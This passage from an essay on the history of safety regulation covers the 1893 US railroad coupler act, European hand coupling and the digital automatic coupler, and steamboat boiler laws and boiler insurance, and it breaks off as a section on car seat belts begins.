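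The industry was divided. Coffin says the Vanderbilt railroads privately encouraged him because they expected every company to adopt the devices eventually. Several northern lines had started to convert their cars but still had to accept unequipped ones from their neighbours, so their workers remained in danger despite the expense. These companies stood to gain from a law that bound every railroad, and supporters of the bill used their situation as an argument for it.

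### The provisions of the act

The U.S. Congress combined several kinds of rule in one short act. Besides the handholds, the automatic couplers due by January 1898 and the $100 penalty for each violation, it contained these provisions:

- From January 1898, every locomotive had to have power brakes on its driving wheels, and every train had to include enough cars with train brakes for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen.
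- A railroad that had fitted enough of its own cars with train brakes could refuse other companies' cars that lacked them.
- From July 1895, freight cars' drawbars, the bars that carry the couplers, had to be at a standard height. The American Railway Association, an industry body, had 90 days to choose the height.
- The ICC had to pass on any violation it learned of to federal prosecutors, who had to sue.
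- The ICC could postpone a railroad's deadline for good cause.
- A worker whom unlawful equipment injured no longer counted as having accepted the risk, even if he had known about the equipment and stayed in his job.

The coupler rule applied to the railroad that hauled the car, whoever owned it. This gave every company a reason to turn away unconverted cars, and a car that no other railroad would take was worth much less to its owner. Railroads were given the right to refuse other companies' cars only for lacking the required brakes. They did not need a similar right for couplers, since hauling a car without automatic couplers would itself be illegal.

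Congress used the industry's own knowledge in the rule on coupler height. Couplers must meet at nearly the same level to grip, and a car sinks on its springs when loaded. The association set the height at 34½ inches above the rails for an empty car on standard-gauge track and let it drop by up to 3 inches under load. The ICC made this official in June 1893. If the association had failed to agree on a height, the ICC would have had to choose one, so the railroads could not block the rule by doing nothing.

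The last provision ended the defence of assumption of risk, which treated a worker who knew of a danger and kept working as having agreed to bear it. The defence could apply to brakemen because they would almost certainly have noticed a link-and-pin coupler. Removing the defence raised L for any railroad that broke the law, in addition to the fine.

### Extensions, inspectors and court rulings

About a third of the cars were still unconverted when the deadline passed. In December 1897 the ICC had given the petitioning railroads two more years, provided they reported their progress every six months, according to the entry *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2* in the government's Monthly Catalog. A second extension added seven months, so the brake and coupler rules did not fully apply until August 1900.

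Four days later, at Promontory in Utah, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to couple a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two makes would not lock together. He went between the vehicles and lost his hand. An appeals court held that the railroad had obeyed the law, since each vehicle had the required device. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that railroads could choose any design but that their couplers had to work with those on the vehicles they were used to join.

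The appeals court's reading would have defeated the purpose of the law. A performance rule for equipment that works in pairs has to require that the two pieces work together. Without that requirement, every company could have bought automatic couplers, and workers would still have had to go between the cars.

The U.S. Congress had already amended the act in 1903 to make this explicit. The original rules covered only cars moving interstate traffic, which led to arguments about local trains and about railroads that ran within one state but exchanged cars with others. The amendment also extended the rules to all trains and cars on any railroad engaged in interstate commerce.

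It also replaced the requirement for a "sufficient" number of braked cars, which McChord says was too vague to enforce. At least half the cars in a train now had to have working brakes under the engineer's control. The ICC could raise this minimum, and raised it to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. An inspector could count cars much more easily than he could prove that an engineer had too few brakes to control a train.

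A 1910 act also required cars to have ladders, steps, hand brakes and roof handholds. Many cars already had these, but their position and design varied, which was dangerous for anyone reaching for them in the dark. The ICC had to prescribe their number, size and position. The rules for these simpler parts were thus more detailed than Congress's original rule for brakes and couplers, which had left the design mostly open.

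The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened liability in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908). Taylor, a brakeman, had died between a car with an automatic coupler and one with a link and pin. Because the coupler deadline had not yet passed when he died, the claim for his family rested on the height rule. One witness said the two couplers differed in height by about four inches, while the railroad measured a difference of one inch. The railroad argued that it had taken reasonable care by building the cars to the right height and supplying metal wedges to raise couplers that had sunk.

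The court ruled that reasonable care was no defence, because Congress had replaced that standard with "an absolute duty". A railroad that used a car with couplers outside the legal height range had to compensate anyone injured as a result. The ruling replaced negligence with something close to strict liability for this equipment. The family still lost its award, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the couplers of a fully loaded car must be exactly 31½ inches high.

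Later rulings extended the duty to couplers that were present but failed to work. Drawbars can also swing sideways on curves and stay off centre, and workers still have to push them back by hand. But in 1996 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad was not automatically liable when a worker hurt his back doing this, because an off-centre drawbar is a normal result of running trains and not a defect.

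Inspection started slowly. The ICC appointed its first inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. In 1904, the first year with complete records and several years after the deadline, inspectors found faulty safety equipment on 311.87 of every 1,000 cars they examined. By 1911 the number had fallen to 44.63. (A scan of McChord's speech shows the 1904 figure as 811.87, but he gives the reduction by 1911 as 267.24, which fits only 311.87.)

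The fines were modest. In 1907 the government sought 45 penalties of $100 each from one railroad (Purnell 1907, *United States v. Atlantic Coast Line R*). Each penalty was roughly what it would have cost to convert one car in 1890. But paying a fine did not make a car legal, so a railroad that kept using it risked another fine and still had to fit the equipment.

### How much the law changed

In 1889, fewer than 8 percent of the country's cars and locomotives had automatic couplers. In 1893, about 300,000 of 1.3 million did, or roughly 23 percent. By mid-1898, 68 percent of cars had them, and Webb reports that 99.3 percent of all equipment did by 1910. Most of the conversion came after the law, but some would have happened anyway.

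New equipment often spreads along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of converted to unconverted units grows by a constant percentage each year. For automatic couplers, this ratio rose from about 0.09 in 1889 to 0.30 in 1893, an increase of 36 percent a year. If it had kept growing at that rate, 59 percent of equipment would have had automatic couplers by mid-1898, 85 percent by the end of 1902 and 98 percent by mid-1910. In fact, 68 percent of cars had them in 1898, and Coffin wrote in December 1902 that every car did.

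By this estimate, the law made only a moderate difference in its first five years. Its main effect was to get couplers onto the last cars several years earlier, since the estimated curve does not pass 95 percent until late 1906. The estimate probably overstates how many couplers railroads would have bought without the law. Some railroads had bought them before 1893 because they expected a law, and the depression that began that year would have slowed voluntary buying.

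Converting the last cars mattered a great deal to the men who did the coupling. With 68 percent of cars converted and cars paired at random, both cars would have had the new coupler only 46 percent of the time, so more than half of all couplings would still have involved at least one link and pin.

McDonald gives yearly counts of trainmen and of those killed or injured in coupling and uncoupling. As rates per 1,000 trainmen they are:

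| Year | Killed | Injured | Year | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 | 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 | 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1895 | 1.20 | 38.5 | 1903 | 0.83 | 11.9 |
| 1896 | 0.96 | 39.6 | 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 | 1905 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| 1898 | 1.07 | 31.0 | 1906 | 0.93 | 12.6 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 | 1907 | 0.86 | 12.8 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 | 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

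The death rate in 1893 was the same as Aldrich's figure for 1889, although the share of equipment with automatic couplers had roughly tripled. One would expect this if the early conversions mostly produced mixed couplings.

More than half of the fall in the death rate between 1893 and 1908 came in 1894, years before the coupler rule took effect. A depression had begun, and the railroads employed nearly 20,000 fewer trainmen than the year before. Aldrich observes that work tends to become more dangerous in booms, when companies operate at full capacity and hire many newcomers, so a slump should make it safer. Among all railroad employees, accidents other than coupling fell by 13 percent per employee in 1894, while coupling accidents fell by 28 percent. As a rough estimate, the depression might therefore explain about half of that year's improvement.

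Between 1893 and 1901, coupling casualties fell from 13.4 to 2.8 per thousand railroad employees, while casualties from all other accidents rose from 26.0 to 38.1. Better reporting may account for some of that rise, but it would have increased the coupling figures too. Among trainmen, the coupling injury rate fell most steeply around the law's final deadline, dropping 60 percent between 1899 and 1901 as the railroads converted their remaining cars. This timing is the best evidence that the law itself, and not just the coupler, prevented injuries.

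The evidence on deaths is weaker. In 1901, the first full year under the rule, the American death rate from coupling was 0.78 per thousand trainmen, still slightly above the British rate of 0.74. It fell to 0.63 in 1902, but rose to 1.06 in 1904 and was still 0.86 in 1907, when almost every car had been converted. The number of trainmen grew by 41 percent between 1902 and 1907, so many must have been new to the work. McChord adds that trains had become longer and heavier and the yards more crowded. Injuries rose much less, perhaps because the new coupler had removed the task in which men lost their fingers, but not the danger of being crushed when they went between the cars to deal with a faulty or misaligned coupler.

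## Europe's freight railways, which kept coupling by hand

Workers across most of Europe still couple freight cars by hand. At DB Cargo, the freight arm of Germany's national railway, workers together lift 30-kilogram couplings onto hooks up to 50,000 times a day, according to Transport Journal. Western Europe never had an equivalent of America's 1893 act, so its railways are the nearest thing to a comparison group for that law.

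European coupling was never as dangerous as the link and pin, so the comparison is imperfect. A European wagon has two sprung buffers at each end, with a hook and a coupling between them. The worker hangs one wagon's coupling on the other's hook and tightens it with a screw. He has to duck between the buffers, but he doesn't have to steer a link into a socket as the wagons collide. Company rules required him to wait until the wagons had stopped. According to the International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, a statistical report from the mid-1920s, workers must have broken such rules every day, since obeying them strictly "would practically amount to sabotage".

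### Attempts to agree on a coupler, 1882 to the 1970s

In 1882 the Verein, an association of German railways and some of their neighbours, began to study automatic couplers to make work safer, as Lommers recounts in *Safety first?*. By the First World War there were more than 2,000 types to examine. The number of designs can't fully explain why the effort failed, since American inventors had patented even more by 1887, when the Master Car Builders chose Janney's. The harder problem was that wagons crossed borders and no parliament could bind every country they ran through, just as no American state could bind its neighbours before Congress acted. De Kemmeter (2020), in *Is automatic coupling on freight wagon will become reality?*, adds that rivalry between France and Germany made the choice of a coupler political.

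Railway managers from most of the world met in Washington in 1905, after American railways had switched to automatic couplers. Almost all agreed that the couplers had worked well there, but they disagreed about whether Europe needed them. The British delegates were satisfied with the speed and safety of their own system. The French delegates brought accident figures from one company, the Nord, and concluded that a new coupler was not worth the risk.

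The Nord's figures were a poor guide to France as a whole. Before the war, French publications reported that coupling accounted for 3.4 percent of all accidents to railway workers. In official counts for 1919 to 1923, which the Labour Office obtained from the French government, it accounted for about 10 percent of deaths and 16 percent of severe injuries.

Britain had a better case for waiting. Around 1900, permanent staff at the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, wanted to compel companies to fit automatic couplers, but the ministry's inspecting officers thought the companies' safety rules were enough. In 1908 Colonel Yorke, who chaired an official committee on the subject, left open whether so few accidents could justify the expense and disruption. He also asked how the railways would deal with the added danger during the changeover, a reasonable worry given what American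 brakemen had said about mixed couplings.

After the war, the pressure for automatic couplers came from labour. International union federations had asked for them since 1905, and in 1919 they demanded a common European type within five years. In 1923 a Swiss workers' delegate persuaded the International Labour Conference to order an inquiry, which led to the Labour Office's report. The International Union of Railways, which the companies had founded in 1922, answered that it needed time to make sure the various couplers were safe. The two organisations negotiated throughout the interwar years without result. De Kemmeter says they could not even agree on how dangerous hand coupling was.

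He also blames unions, which he says resisted a device that would cut jobs. Some local unions may have done so, but the international federations' resolutions between 1905 and 1921 all favoured the coupler. A simpler explanation for the deadlock is that the Labour Office could only recommend an international agreement, while the railways that would have to pay for one could keep studying the question indefinitely.

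The Soviet Union adopted automatic couplers on its own. Its engineers designed the SA-3 coupler in 1932, and its railways began fitting it in 1935 and finished in 1957, after an interruption during the Second World War. A single government owned the fleet, so it both paid for the conversion and received the savings, and it did not need other countries to agree. Even so, the conversion took 22 years, while American railroads needed about seven from the passage of the law to its final deadline.

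Western railways tried again in the 1960s, and in the 1970s they had a design ready in western and eastern versions, but they never introduced it. According to de Kemmeter, they could not reach a consensus, and wagon owners thought converting so many wagons would cost too much for what they would gain. The German manufacturer Knorr-Bremse also developed a cheaper automatic coupler that was compatible with ordinary wagons, so owners could fit it where it was worthwhile without waiting for others, but this project failed too. De Kemmeter's article gives no references, but if he is right, the private benefit was too small even when owners could act alone, so coordination was not the only obstacle.

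### Whether hand coupling cost lives

Aldrich gives death rates for American and British trainmen over the years in which America converted. Subtracting coupling from the total gives the rates for all other causes:

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 | Change, 1889–1901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 | −55% |
| America, other causes | 6.79 | 5.25 | 6.57 | −3% |
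| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 | −21% |
| Britain, other causes | 3.32 | 2.39 | 1.47 | −56% |

In 1889 coupling was nearly twice as deadly in America as in Britain. By 1901 automatic couplers had brought America's death rate from coupling down to roughly the level Britain had reached with hand coupling, so a country could evidently keep that rate fairly low without them.

But the table also contains good evidence that automatic couplers worked. Coupling became much safer in America but only a little safer in Britain, even though the rest of a trainman's job hardly changed in America and became much safer in Britain. If American coupling deaths had fallen by only the British 21 percent, the rate in 1901 would have been 1.36 per thousand, and about 120 more trainmen would have died that year. This estimate includes the effect of couplers that railroads would have bought without a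 law.

British coupling kept getting safer after 1901. Between 1911 and 1914 it caused about 13 deaths a year, according to the Labour Office. Britain had about 40,000 guards, brakesmen and shunters (the workers who put trains together in yards). Even if all the dead came from this group, the rate was about 0.33 per thousand, less than half the American rate of 0.70 in 1908.

Yorke had attributed Britain's low figures to better lighting, better discipline and the removal of an older fitting called the D shackle, but above all to the shunting pole. The pole let a worker couple goods wagons without going between them, though it did not work on passenger carriages. A railway could hand out poles without changing its wagons or waiting for other companies, so interchange was no obstacle. The pole would not have satisfied the American act's coupler rule, but a performance rule that only forbade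 sending workers between wagons would have allowed it.

Shunting as a whole remained very dangerous. From 1904 to 1913, accidents involving moving trains and wagons killed one British shunter in 425 each year, about two and a half times the death rate of British miners shortly after the First World War.

On the Continent, where workers still went between the wagons, coupling killed far more people than in Britain. The Labour Office compared coupling deaths per thousand railway employees of all kinds. The rate was 0.02 in Britain and 0.08 to 0.15 in most continental countries. In the United States it was 0.14 between 1905 and 1914, down from 0.50 in 1893. Its report concludes that coupling was riskier in most of continental Europe than in America.

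This conclusion rests partly on what looks like a mistake. The report gives North America 0.08 to 0.09 coupling deaths per million train-kilometres, against a typical continental rate of 0.11 to 0.12. But its own counts for the United States, 222 deaths a year over 1,167 million train-miles, give 0.12 per million train-kilometres. (Elsewhere it lists the number of American trainmen as the number of couplings they carried out.) With the figure corrected, America, with automatic couplers, and the Continent, with hand coupling, had about the same death rate on either measure.

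The Labour Office warned that its figures were not strictly comparable. Germany and the United States counted a death only if it came within 24 hours of the accident, while Britain also counted people who died months later, so Britain's low rate would be even lower under the German and American definition. The American employee count included office and workshop staff whom several European countries left out, which makes the American rate per employee somewhat too low by comparison. Injury figures are hardly comparable at all, because Britain counted any injury that kept a worker off the job for a day, while France counted only those that did so for more than 20 days.

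Automatic couplers would probably have saved lives on the Continent, even though the death rate from coupling was the same there as in America. American railways were much more dangerous in other ways. Accidents of all kinds killed 2.17 of every thousand American railway employees a year between 1905 and 1914, while no European country in the report had a rate above 1.17. Coupling's share of deaths is therefore more informative. In America it fell from 16 percent in 1893 to 7 percent in 1905–1909. On the Continent it was about 13 percent.

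With America's later ratio of coupling deaths to other deaths, continental railways would have lost about 95 workers a year to coupling instead of 190. The lack of a mandate may therefore have led to about 90 extra deaths a year on the Continent in the early twentieth century. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different years and assumes that other accidents reflect how dangerous a railway was overall. In Britain, automatic couplers could have saved at most the 13 or so workers who died coupling each year.

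### The digital automatic coupler

The current European plan is for a digital automatic coupler, which joins two wagons, connects their brake pipes and adds a power and data line along the train. The simpler version couples automatically, and a more advanced one also uncouples automatically. The power and data line could also automate brake tests, which crews now do by walking along the train.

Europe's Rail's *Digital Automatic Coupling* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis by the EU's rail research partnership, covers the conversion of about 410,000 wagons and 17,000 locomotives. A wagon with the new coupler can't join one with a screw coupling. Around 210,000 wagons move between different trains, so the plan is to convert them all within two or three weeks, after long preparation. The rest mostly run in fixed sets, so their owners can convert them gradually. Locomotives would get a hybrid coupler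 that fits both types. The analysis forecasts a higher risk of accidents during the changeover, as Yorke had feared in 1908, and includes €75 million a year for countermeasures.

The same analysis puts the initial investment at €11 billion to €15 billion. De la Haye (2024), in *Summary on draft DAC deployment funding/financing mechanisms*, cites an industry estimate of €13 billion in 2021 prices and says inflation would add at least €2 billion, for a total of about €15 billion.

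Seven rail associations, mostly from central and eastern Europe, consider the official price of €5,000 far too low, according to *DAC implementation might cost 9 times more than expected* (2024). RAILTARGET mentions €40,000 to €45,000 per wagon for the most advanced version, including installation. For 410,000 wagons, that would be €16 billion to €18 billion, excluding locomotives. The gap between the totals is smaller than the headline suggests, because €5,000 is roughly the price of one coupler, while the official total averages €27,000 to €37,000 per wagon including electronics, installation and locomotives.

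Railway companies and wagon-leasing firms would pay most of the cost. Europe's Rail estimates that the benefits over 30 years would be 1.9 to 2.8 times the costs. But 41 to 49 percent of the benefits would come from less pollution, congestion and greenhouse gas as freight moved from road to rail, and the companies could not collect those benefits. Customers who ship goods would also gain. Over ten years, the longest period that rail companies normally consider for an investment, the benefits would be only 0.5 to 1.0 times the costs, even including the gains to society. The main forecast assumes that rail freight doubles by 2050. If it kept growing as slowly as it did from 2012 to 2019, the 30-year ratio of benefits to costs for the version with automatic brake tests would fall from 2.4 to 1.8.

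Workers' safety is a small part of this calculation, perhaps smaller than it should be. European accident statistics do not have to include accidents at terminals and sidings, where much of the coupling happens, and according to the analysis they probably omit many shunting accidents.

The coupler therefore depends on other firms, as the hose fitting does, and benefits outsiders, as the crash valve does. De la Haye adds that the industry's profit margins are low or negative. A mandate could solve the coordination problem, but it would not make the investment profitable for the companies.

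A mandate without public money might backfire. The American law bound every interstate railroad, and none of them competed with trucks. Because European railways do, a law that raised only their costs could push freight onto the roads and lose much of the benefit that justifies the coupler. The industry has asked for substantial public funding, enough to keep rail freight competitive.

Railway Supply's *Automatic digital couplers by 2030* (2023) described a plan, which rail operators strongly opposed, to make the coupler mandatory throughout the EU's freight fleet by the end of 2030. A few months later the industry proposed a slower timetable, with up to 100 trial trains from late 2026, a legal and financial framework by 2028 and conversion between 2028 and 2032. In June 2026 Europe's Rail was still working on how to integrate the hybrid coupler. In September the German government provided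 nearly €36 million for further trials, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026). Neither the integration work nor the funding requires owners to convert their wagons by a particular date.

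## Steam boilers: federal inspection on boats, insurers on land

Unlike a coupler, a boiler works equally well whatever equipment other firms use, so an owner who maintained his was safer even if no competitor did the same. He had reason to maintain it, since an explosion usually wrecked his own boat or factory. In the adoption condition, n(x) was zero and the firm's own savings, s, were large. American boilers still exploded often. Over about three decades, 185 steamboats exploded on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

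### Why boilers burst

Western steamboats made steam in a row of up to seven iron cylinders, each about 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A fire burned at one end, and two flues carried the hot gas through the water inside. Water covering the flues kept the metal from overheating. If the level dropped, the exposed iron grew hot and weak and could give way at ordinary pressure. When the boiler burst, much of the remaining water immediately turned to steam because it was far above its normal boiling point.

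Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* why explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The main engine drove the pumps that fed the boilers, so when a boat stopped to load, its pumps stopped too. Crews kept up steam to save time, and the water boiled away. The remedy was the "doctor" pump, which worked even when the boat was standing still. It came into wide use shortly before 1852.

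Boilers also burst because the pressure was too high or the iron too weak. A safety valve lets steam out above a set pressure, but only if nobody has added weight to it or let it rust shut. Testing the plates finds bad iron before a boilermaker uses it. In a hydrostatic test, an inspector fills the cold boiler with water and raises the pressure above the boiler's working level. A weak boiler then leaks or splits without exploding, because water under pressure stores very little energy. Even a sound boiler needed a competent engineer, and some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months.

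Few people understood why boilers exploded when, in 1830, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it.

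These findings influenced Congress but reached few of the people who ran boilers. The Institute serialised the report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849.

### The acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, the first federal safety regulation. Owners had to have their boilers certified as sound every six months. They paid each inspector $5, and the act did not say what tests to apply. According to Langlois and colleagues, these fees were the inspectors' only income, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which held down the pressure but let more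 water escape as steam.

The act relied more on punishment after an accident. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a civil suit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. This should have raised L, the liability an owner could avoid by taking care. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. These are the two weaknesses of liability that Shavell describes. A document Congress published soon afterwards credited the act with some improvement but concluded that it "falls far short" of protecting the public.

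The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers in August 1852. Each major port got an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers on government salaries, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw them all. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the customs office. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. A steamer could not get a licence to carry passengers without the inspectors' certificate.

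The new act also required inspectors to test high-pressure boilers every year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. A new 42-inch boiler with quarter-inch plates could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with that one's. Boilermakers had to use wrought iron stamped with its quality and its manufacturer's name. High-pressure boilers needed metal plugs that melted and let out steam if the boiler overheated. These were design rules, but the rule on water supply was a performance rule, because it allowed any pump that kept the water four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving.

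Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and anyone who overloaded a valve risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly licence, which the inspectors could revoke. Ferries, tugs and boats without passengers were exempt from the new requirements.

Eastern owners tended to oppose the act, but western owners wanted better inspection and pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licences may have removed the temptation for each owner to save money by hiring unqualified men. Enforcement was uneven at first. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the New York inspectors were too lenient with owners. Bernhardt (2008) recounts in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* how practical engineers resisted a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced.

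### Deaths before and after each act

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke argued that the mounting deaths persuaded a reluctant country that owners' self-interest could not protect the public. Langlois and colleagues question whether the unregulated system was failing. They combined records of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled on western rivers. The table adds up their yearly figures, starting in 1831 because their traffic figures for 1830 are identical to those for 1828, probably by mistake.

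| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21.1 | 246 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 450 | 10.4 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 1,107 | 8.2 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from the 1838 act, but the yearly figures make that finding less certain. The explosion rate stayed close to 22 per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, then fell by more than half in 1839 and never returned to its old level. The inspections were perfunctory and probably didn't cause the drop, but the threat of prison or the shock of the *Moselle* explosion may have made crews more careful.

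Whatever the cause, progress then slowed. Between 1839–1845 and 1846–1852, the explosion rate fell by about a fifth, while the death rate rose by nearly a third. This is hard to reconcile with Langlois and colleagues' description of a system that was "steadily increasing boiler safety" without regulation. Their comparison with car accidents is more convincing. In the 1840s, boiler explosions killed about as many people per person-mile as American car accidents killed per vehicle-mile a century later, although this excludes steamboat fires and sinkings.

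The effect of the 1852 act is much clearer. Western steamboats had 16 explosions in 1852 and 5 in 1853, the first year under the new rules, even though traffic grew by 13 percent. In Langlois and colleagues' statistical model, the explosion rate after the act was about 65 percent lower than other factors would predict. They found no similar drop when they tested for one starting in 1848 or 1850. Because the Patent Office's large printing came out in 1849, this result counts against their suggestion that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules.

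Their estimates imply that there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, instead of 47, if the trend before the act had continued. At 12 deaths per explosion, the average both before and after the act, the difference is about 1,000 lives. Better pumps and gauges were already spreading, but probably too gradually to have cut explosions so much in one year. The explosion rate was 77 percent below the prediction in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860, because the model predicted that boats would become much safer even without the act. Part of the law's effect, as with the last railroad couplers, was to bring an improvement forward by several years.

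### Insurance on land

No federal rule covered factory boilers. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* describes how the French government set safety standards for them, while Britain relied on industrialists to regulate themselves. Steam users in Manchester formed an inspection association in 1855, after a disastrous explosion the year before, but it paid nothing if a boiler blew up. Another British company began to combine inspection with insurance in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded on June 30, 1866, brought the idea to the United States. The company, now called HSB, says its first president considered it the first American company devoted mainly to industrial safety.

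*Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (Fitch, about 1916) reports that boiler insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection. Hartford at first charged annual premiums of 1 to 1.5 percent of the amount insured. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of coverage paid $40 a year at 80 pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures.

This gave owners a reason to keep the pressure down, but a weak one, and by the early 1880s pressure had little effect on the rate. Fitch later recommended a basic premium, in dollars, of

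2M + N(0.10M + 25) + D

where M is the amount insured in thousands of dollars, N is the number of boilers and D adjusts for the local cost of inspection. Three boilers with $50,000 of cover would cost $190 plus D. Nothing in the formula depends on the boilers' condition, so a careful owner and a careless one would pay the same.

Hartford had more influence through its power to refuse cover. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for February 1869, when Hartford had about 2,500 boilers under its care. That month its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair, and the owners began replacing them. Hartford insured a boiler only after its owner had put it in good repair. An owner who refused to do so would have had to bear the whole risk of an explosion himself.

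Suppose $20 of a $40 premium paid for inspection. Inspection would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a total $4,000 loss by half a percentage point. An owner with two boilers might never see an explosion and could hardly tell whether inspection was worth the money, but a company with thousands of boilers could learn this from its own losses.

An insurer could also learn what to look for. Hartford complained that state and city laws required only a pressure test, which did not check for scale or internal corrosion. Its own inspectors looked inside the boilers, and one knocked a hole in a corroded plate just by tapping it with his hammer. They found many similar cases in places where the law already required yearly inspections.

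It is hard to tell how many explosions this work prevented. Fitch reports a "declining loss ratio" but gives no figures. Average premiums fell below 1 percent of the amount insured by 1913, which is consistent with falling losses, but larger policies and competition from other insurers could have had the same effect. Even a very low loss rate would be weak evidence that the work prevented explosions, because the company turned away boilers in bad repair.

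Overloaded safety valves made up 22 of the 226 defects that inspectors found in February 1869, or about 10 percent, but only 1,489 of the 178,992 they found in 1915, or less than 1 percent. The share may have fallen partly because inspectors changed what they recorded, but owners had probably also learned not to overload the valves.

Hartford's early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings. Insurers later added coverage for the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. At first, the company made work safer because explosions that killed workers also destroyed the property it insured. No insurer had the same reason to worry about link-and-pin couplers, which could crush a brakeman's hand without damaging the cars.

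Insurance also did little for owners who chose not to buy it. Railroads left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, although explosions had done hundreds of thousands of dollars of damage. The Interstate Commerce Commission eventually required its approval for the boilers' design, construction and inspection, and Fitch saw signs that explosions were already becoming rarer.

### The Brockton explosion and the boiler code

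On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where about 400 people were at work. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 and injuring 117. The boiler had been insured since 1891. Hartford's inspector had examined its interior less than three months earlier and found no defects, according to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) in The Locomotive, the company's own magazine. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) calls the boiler over-worked, but by Hartford's account it had stood idle from that inspection until the day before the explosion.

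The probable cause was a crack where two plates overlapped at a riveted seam. Such cracks start on the hidden faces between the plates, so an inspector may see nothing until one breaks through. Five experts, all state or insurance inspectors, told the inquest that no known test could find these cracks. They had an interest in that conclusion, but the district attorney agreed and blamed the type of boiler. Insurers had known about the cracks and covered such boilers anyway. Makers could already join plates edge to edge instead. The National Board, an inspectors' organisation, dates the first boilers built that way to before 1900. Unlike inspection, a rule for building new boilers could correct the design.

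The Brockton disaster was also difficult for insurers because it was so large. It caused about $250,000 in property damage, equal to a year's premiums from 6,250 owners at Hartford's original $40 rate. Fitch thought such disasters were as hard for insurers to predict as earthquakes, and advised them to rely on the best possible inspection. Ordinary boiler failures were frequent enough for insurers to price and usually had causes that inspectors could find. That may not be true of the losses that insurance for AI developers would have to cover.

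After shoe-factory explosions in Brockton and, in 1906, in Lynn, Massachusetts created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The Massachusetts General Court also passed *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* in 1908. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911.

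Separate state rules would have been awkward for makers who sold boilers in several states. They already had some experience with a common standard, because their trade association had adopted Hartford's specifications in 1889. In 1911 the engineers' society set up a committee, which included an insurance engineer, to write a single code. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some boiler makers objected to the code's pressure limits, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. The society completed the first edition in 1914 and published it in 1915.

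The code was not legally binding until states wrote it into law. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states have now adopted parts of it. The process was slow, and South Carolina passed a boiler safety law only around 2005, according to the National Board. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 13*, either state inspectors or insurers' inspectors can do the required inspections. Owners therefore can't avoid inspection by going without insurance, and the state doesn't have to inspect every boiler itself.

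## Seat belts, airbags and automatic braking in cars

An exploding boiler destroyed its owner's property, but a carmaker loses nothing of its own when a customer dies in one of its cars, so s and n(x) in the adoption condition are close to zero for a seat belt. That leaves d, the extra that buyers will pay for safety, and L, the liability the device lets the carmaker avoid. American carmakers believed for much of the twentieth century that d was also close to zero.

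### Seat belts and the belief that safety doesn't sell

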